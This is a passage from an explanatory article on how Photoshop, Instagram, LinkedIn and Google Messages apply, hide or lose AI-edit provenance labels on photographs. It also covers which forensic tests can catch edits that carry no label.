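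Brinsa defends the newspaper's rule because a photographer on deadline can check a version number in seconds, whereas nobody can see which technology an automatic mode has used. But Auto mode dates from October 2024, so photographers who stay on Photoshop 2026 can still use generative AI without noticing. The rule stops them from using the newest tools, but it doesn't guarantee that their files will have no label or that their photographs will have no generated pixels.

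### Whether users can switch it off

*AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026) distinguishes Photoshop's automatic AI label from the older Content Credentials, which record the editing history only if the user turns them on. A user of Lightroom, another Adobe photo editor, found the AI label on photographs edited with Generative Remove even though Content Credentials were off. A moderator replied that this was by design and suggested the non-generative Heal tool for small retouches.

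Several users tested Photoshop itself during 2026:

| Date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March | Generative Fill, exported with Content Credentials off | No credentials in the file |
| April | Every layer of a project with generated content deleted and replaced by a blank one | Export notice still reported AI content |
| June | Generative Remove in version 27.8 | User could decline the credentials at export |
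| Late 2026 | Generative Fill in Photoshop 2027, with both credential settings at "None" | Label in every JPEG, PNG and WebP file |

The March result comes from the Adobe forum thread *Will content credentials ever be optional*, and the June one from *Photoshop forcing Content Credentials on ALL exports, regardless of AI usage* (2026). Brinsa ran the last test. Each result is one person's experience, but their order fits Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency* (2026), which dates the gradual rollout of automatic metadata to August. Users could often leave the label out before then, but Adobe no longer intended to allow this afterwards.

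The rollout covered Adobe's apps in general, so going back to Photoshop 2026 probably doesn't avoid the label. Files that users exported before August may contain generative fills with no record, so the version alone doesn't show whether a fill was recorded.

The April test, ThioJoe's *Photoshop forces AI-generated label even after AI layers are removed or hidden* (2026), shows that a picture can be labelled even when no generated pixels remain in it. The signature would be valid, and it would be true that somebody had used generative AI in the project, but a viewer would wrongly conclude that the picture contained a fill. A conservator who removed a fill would also keep the old entry, but would add another recording the removal. ThioJoe suggests tying the flag to individual layers, so that Photoshop would label an export only if it included a generated layer.

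Other reports may have the same cause. The user who started the June thread complained that Photoshop labelled every export, with or without AI. In November a professional photographer wrote that Instagram was labelling clients' pictures although they came straight from camera files. He said Photoshop 2026 had displayed a notice about an AI-generated image when he exported them. The cause could be a document that had once held a generated layer, the Remove tool in Auto mode, or a fault in the software. An outsider can't tell which without his working files.

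### Labels on small edits

In 2024, Meta introduced the label "Made with AI" on Instagram, which it owns. PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024) shows a photograph of the Galata Tower in Istanbul that received the label after someone removed one speck of dust with Generative Fill. After the label appeared on his picture of Mount Fuji, the photographer Peter Yan publicly asked the head of Instagram why. Meta explained only that it used "industry-standard indicators", so in June PetaPixel tested Photoshop tools to find out which ones triggered the label (*This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’*, 2024).

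Some of the labelled pictures had no generative fill. Eric Paré makes patterns with moving lights during long exposures, and Instagram labelled photographs he took on the Uyuni salt flats in Bolivia. In PetaPixel's *Instagram’s ‘Made With AI’ Tag is Inaccurate, Misleading, and Needs to Go* (2024), Paré says he had run them through an AI noise-reduction program. He also posted a picture of the shot on his camera's screen, which is better evidence of what the camera recorded than the label.

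Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI info" in July 2024. Digital Camera World's *Meta updates its "Made with AI" labels after backlash* questions whether the new wording protects photographers any better. In September, Meta moved the label into a menu for content it detected as AI-edited but kept it in plain view for content it detected as AI-generated.

"AI info" is less misleading than "Made with AI" on a retouched photograph, but it also gives viewers less information. Hiding the label on edited pictures benefits both a photographer who removed a speck of dust and someone who used Generative Fill to remove a witness from the scene of an accident. Both edits have the same source-type code, so Meta could distinguish them only if the record included the optional region or description.

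Forensic tests can't confirm that the speck was the only edit, because the sensor test misses fills that small. The sensor test could still show that nobody filled a larger area, such as one the size of a person, since Photoshop splices its fills into the original image and a newspaper can ask its photographer for the camera. But in most newsrooms, comparing the published picture with the photographer's original file would be quicker and more complete.

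### Labels lost or hidden after upload

Even an accurate label helps only if viewers can see it. In 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, audited 516 posts of AI-generated content on several large platforms and found that the platforms had correctly labelled only about 30% of them. The same year, The Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was artificial, and it did so in the description.

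Suppose one post in ten in a feed is wholly generated, and the platform labels 30% of these and no real ones. Of 1,000 posts, 30 would be correctly labelled, and the 970 unlabelled posts would include 70 generated ones. The absence of a label would therefore lower the chance that a post is generated only from 10% to about 7%.

Both audits predate the legal duties of August 2026 and covered generated content, so neither gives a rate for photographs with a filled area. Brinsa compared the two kinds in late 2026 by posting one of each on LinkedIn, which states that it shows a Content Credentials icon on any image that has them. The icon stayed on an image generated by Adobe's Firefly. On a Photoshop export with an AI record, the icon appeared while Brinsa was writing the post but was missing after publication.

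One picture of each kind isn't enough to estimate a rate, and the result doesn't show whether LinkedIn removed the record or only stopped displaying it. Downloading the published picture and opening it in a program that reads Content Credentials would help settle that. If the record is still in the file, a checker can read it even though ordinary viewers can't. If it is gone, she would need a watermark or another way to find a stored copy.

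Adobe leaves these decisions to the platforms, and the law is only beginning to limit them. California's ban on knowingly stripping provenance data starts on 1 January 2027, according to ComplexDiscovery's *California’s AI Transparency Act Arrives Alongside Europe’s Article 50*. China has gone further, requiring providers since September 2025 to put a label in the metadata of generated content, and requiring platforms that distribute the content to look for the label and show a notice. Its rules also forbid maliciously removing, altering or forging a label.

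An image can lose its provenance record without passing through a platform. In Brinsa's test, a picture exported from Photoshop as a BMP file carried no record, because the format has nowhere to store one. Few people publish BMP files, but anyone can convert one to JPEG. Adobe's *Watermarks for Generative AI content FAQ* (2026) describes an industry shift away from relying on embedded metadata alone.

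When a picture has lost its label, a forensic test is a better substitute if the picture was wholly generated than if it was edited, because most whole-image detectors miss spliced fills. The one-off LinkedIn test and Meta's hidden menu both suggest that viewers are also less likely to see labels on edited photographs than on wholly generated pictures.

### Edits that never had a label

Editing software never writes a provenance record for some edits, so they have no label to preserve. This is the only one of these failures that platforms could not reduce by preserving every label. How much a forensic test can show depends on how the editor made the change.

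| Unlabelled edit | Test most likely to catch it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Copying wall over a person with the Clone Stamp | Search for duplicated areas | Compression and repetitive scenes |
| Replacing the sky | Sensor noise fingerprint | Overexposed sky carries no fingerprint |
| Generative Fill exported without credentials | Localization program such as TruFor | Small fills, AI upscaling |
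| Removing a speck with any tool | None | Too few pixels |

The Clone Stamp copies pixels from elsewhere in the picture, so the searches for duplicated areas used in the 2000s still apply to it, though they are useless against generative fills. A soft brush or a change of brightness would make the copies inexact and harder to find.

A new sky usually fails the sensor test even if the photographer took it with the same camera, because resizing or moving it puts the fingerprint out of place. If it keeps its original size and position, it carries the right pattern for those pixels and passes. (CAPA Canada accepts the tool only if the photographer captured the replacement sky, which makes that case more likely than it would be with a stranger's picture.)

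When a generative fill has no label, the best option is one of the localization programs that outlined Photoshop's fills well in TGIF2. But their scores there don't show how many false alarms a newsroom should expect.

### What apps show when there is no record

Google Messages began showing Content Credentials on Android phones in September 2026. To find them, a user holds a finger on a picture, taps "Info" and looks for a section called "How this was made" (Sood, 2026, *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*). This section can show that a camera captured the picture and that someone later edited it with AI or other tools. If the record shows an edit but not whether AI was involved, the app displays the words "may have been edited by AI tools".

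That wording usefully distinguishes an incomplete record from one that lists only ordinary edits. The recipient still can't tell from it whether generative fill was used, and she would need the original photograph or the sender's account to find out.

If the file has no compatible credentials, the section doesn't appear, and Sood warns that this doesn't mean the file is authentic or unedited. Leaving the section out is more accurate than a notice such as "no AI detected", but a user who is used to seeing histories may still be reassured by its absence.

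The feature is also missing from the web version of Google Messages, so someone can see a photograph's history on their phone but not on their computer, even though the file is unchanged.
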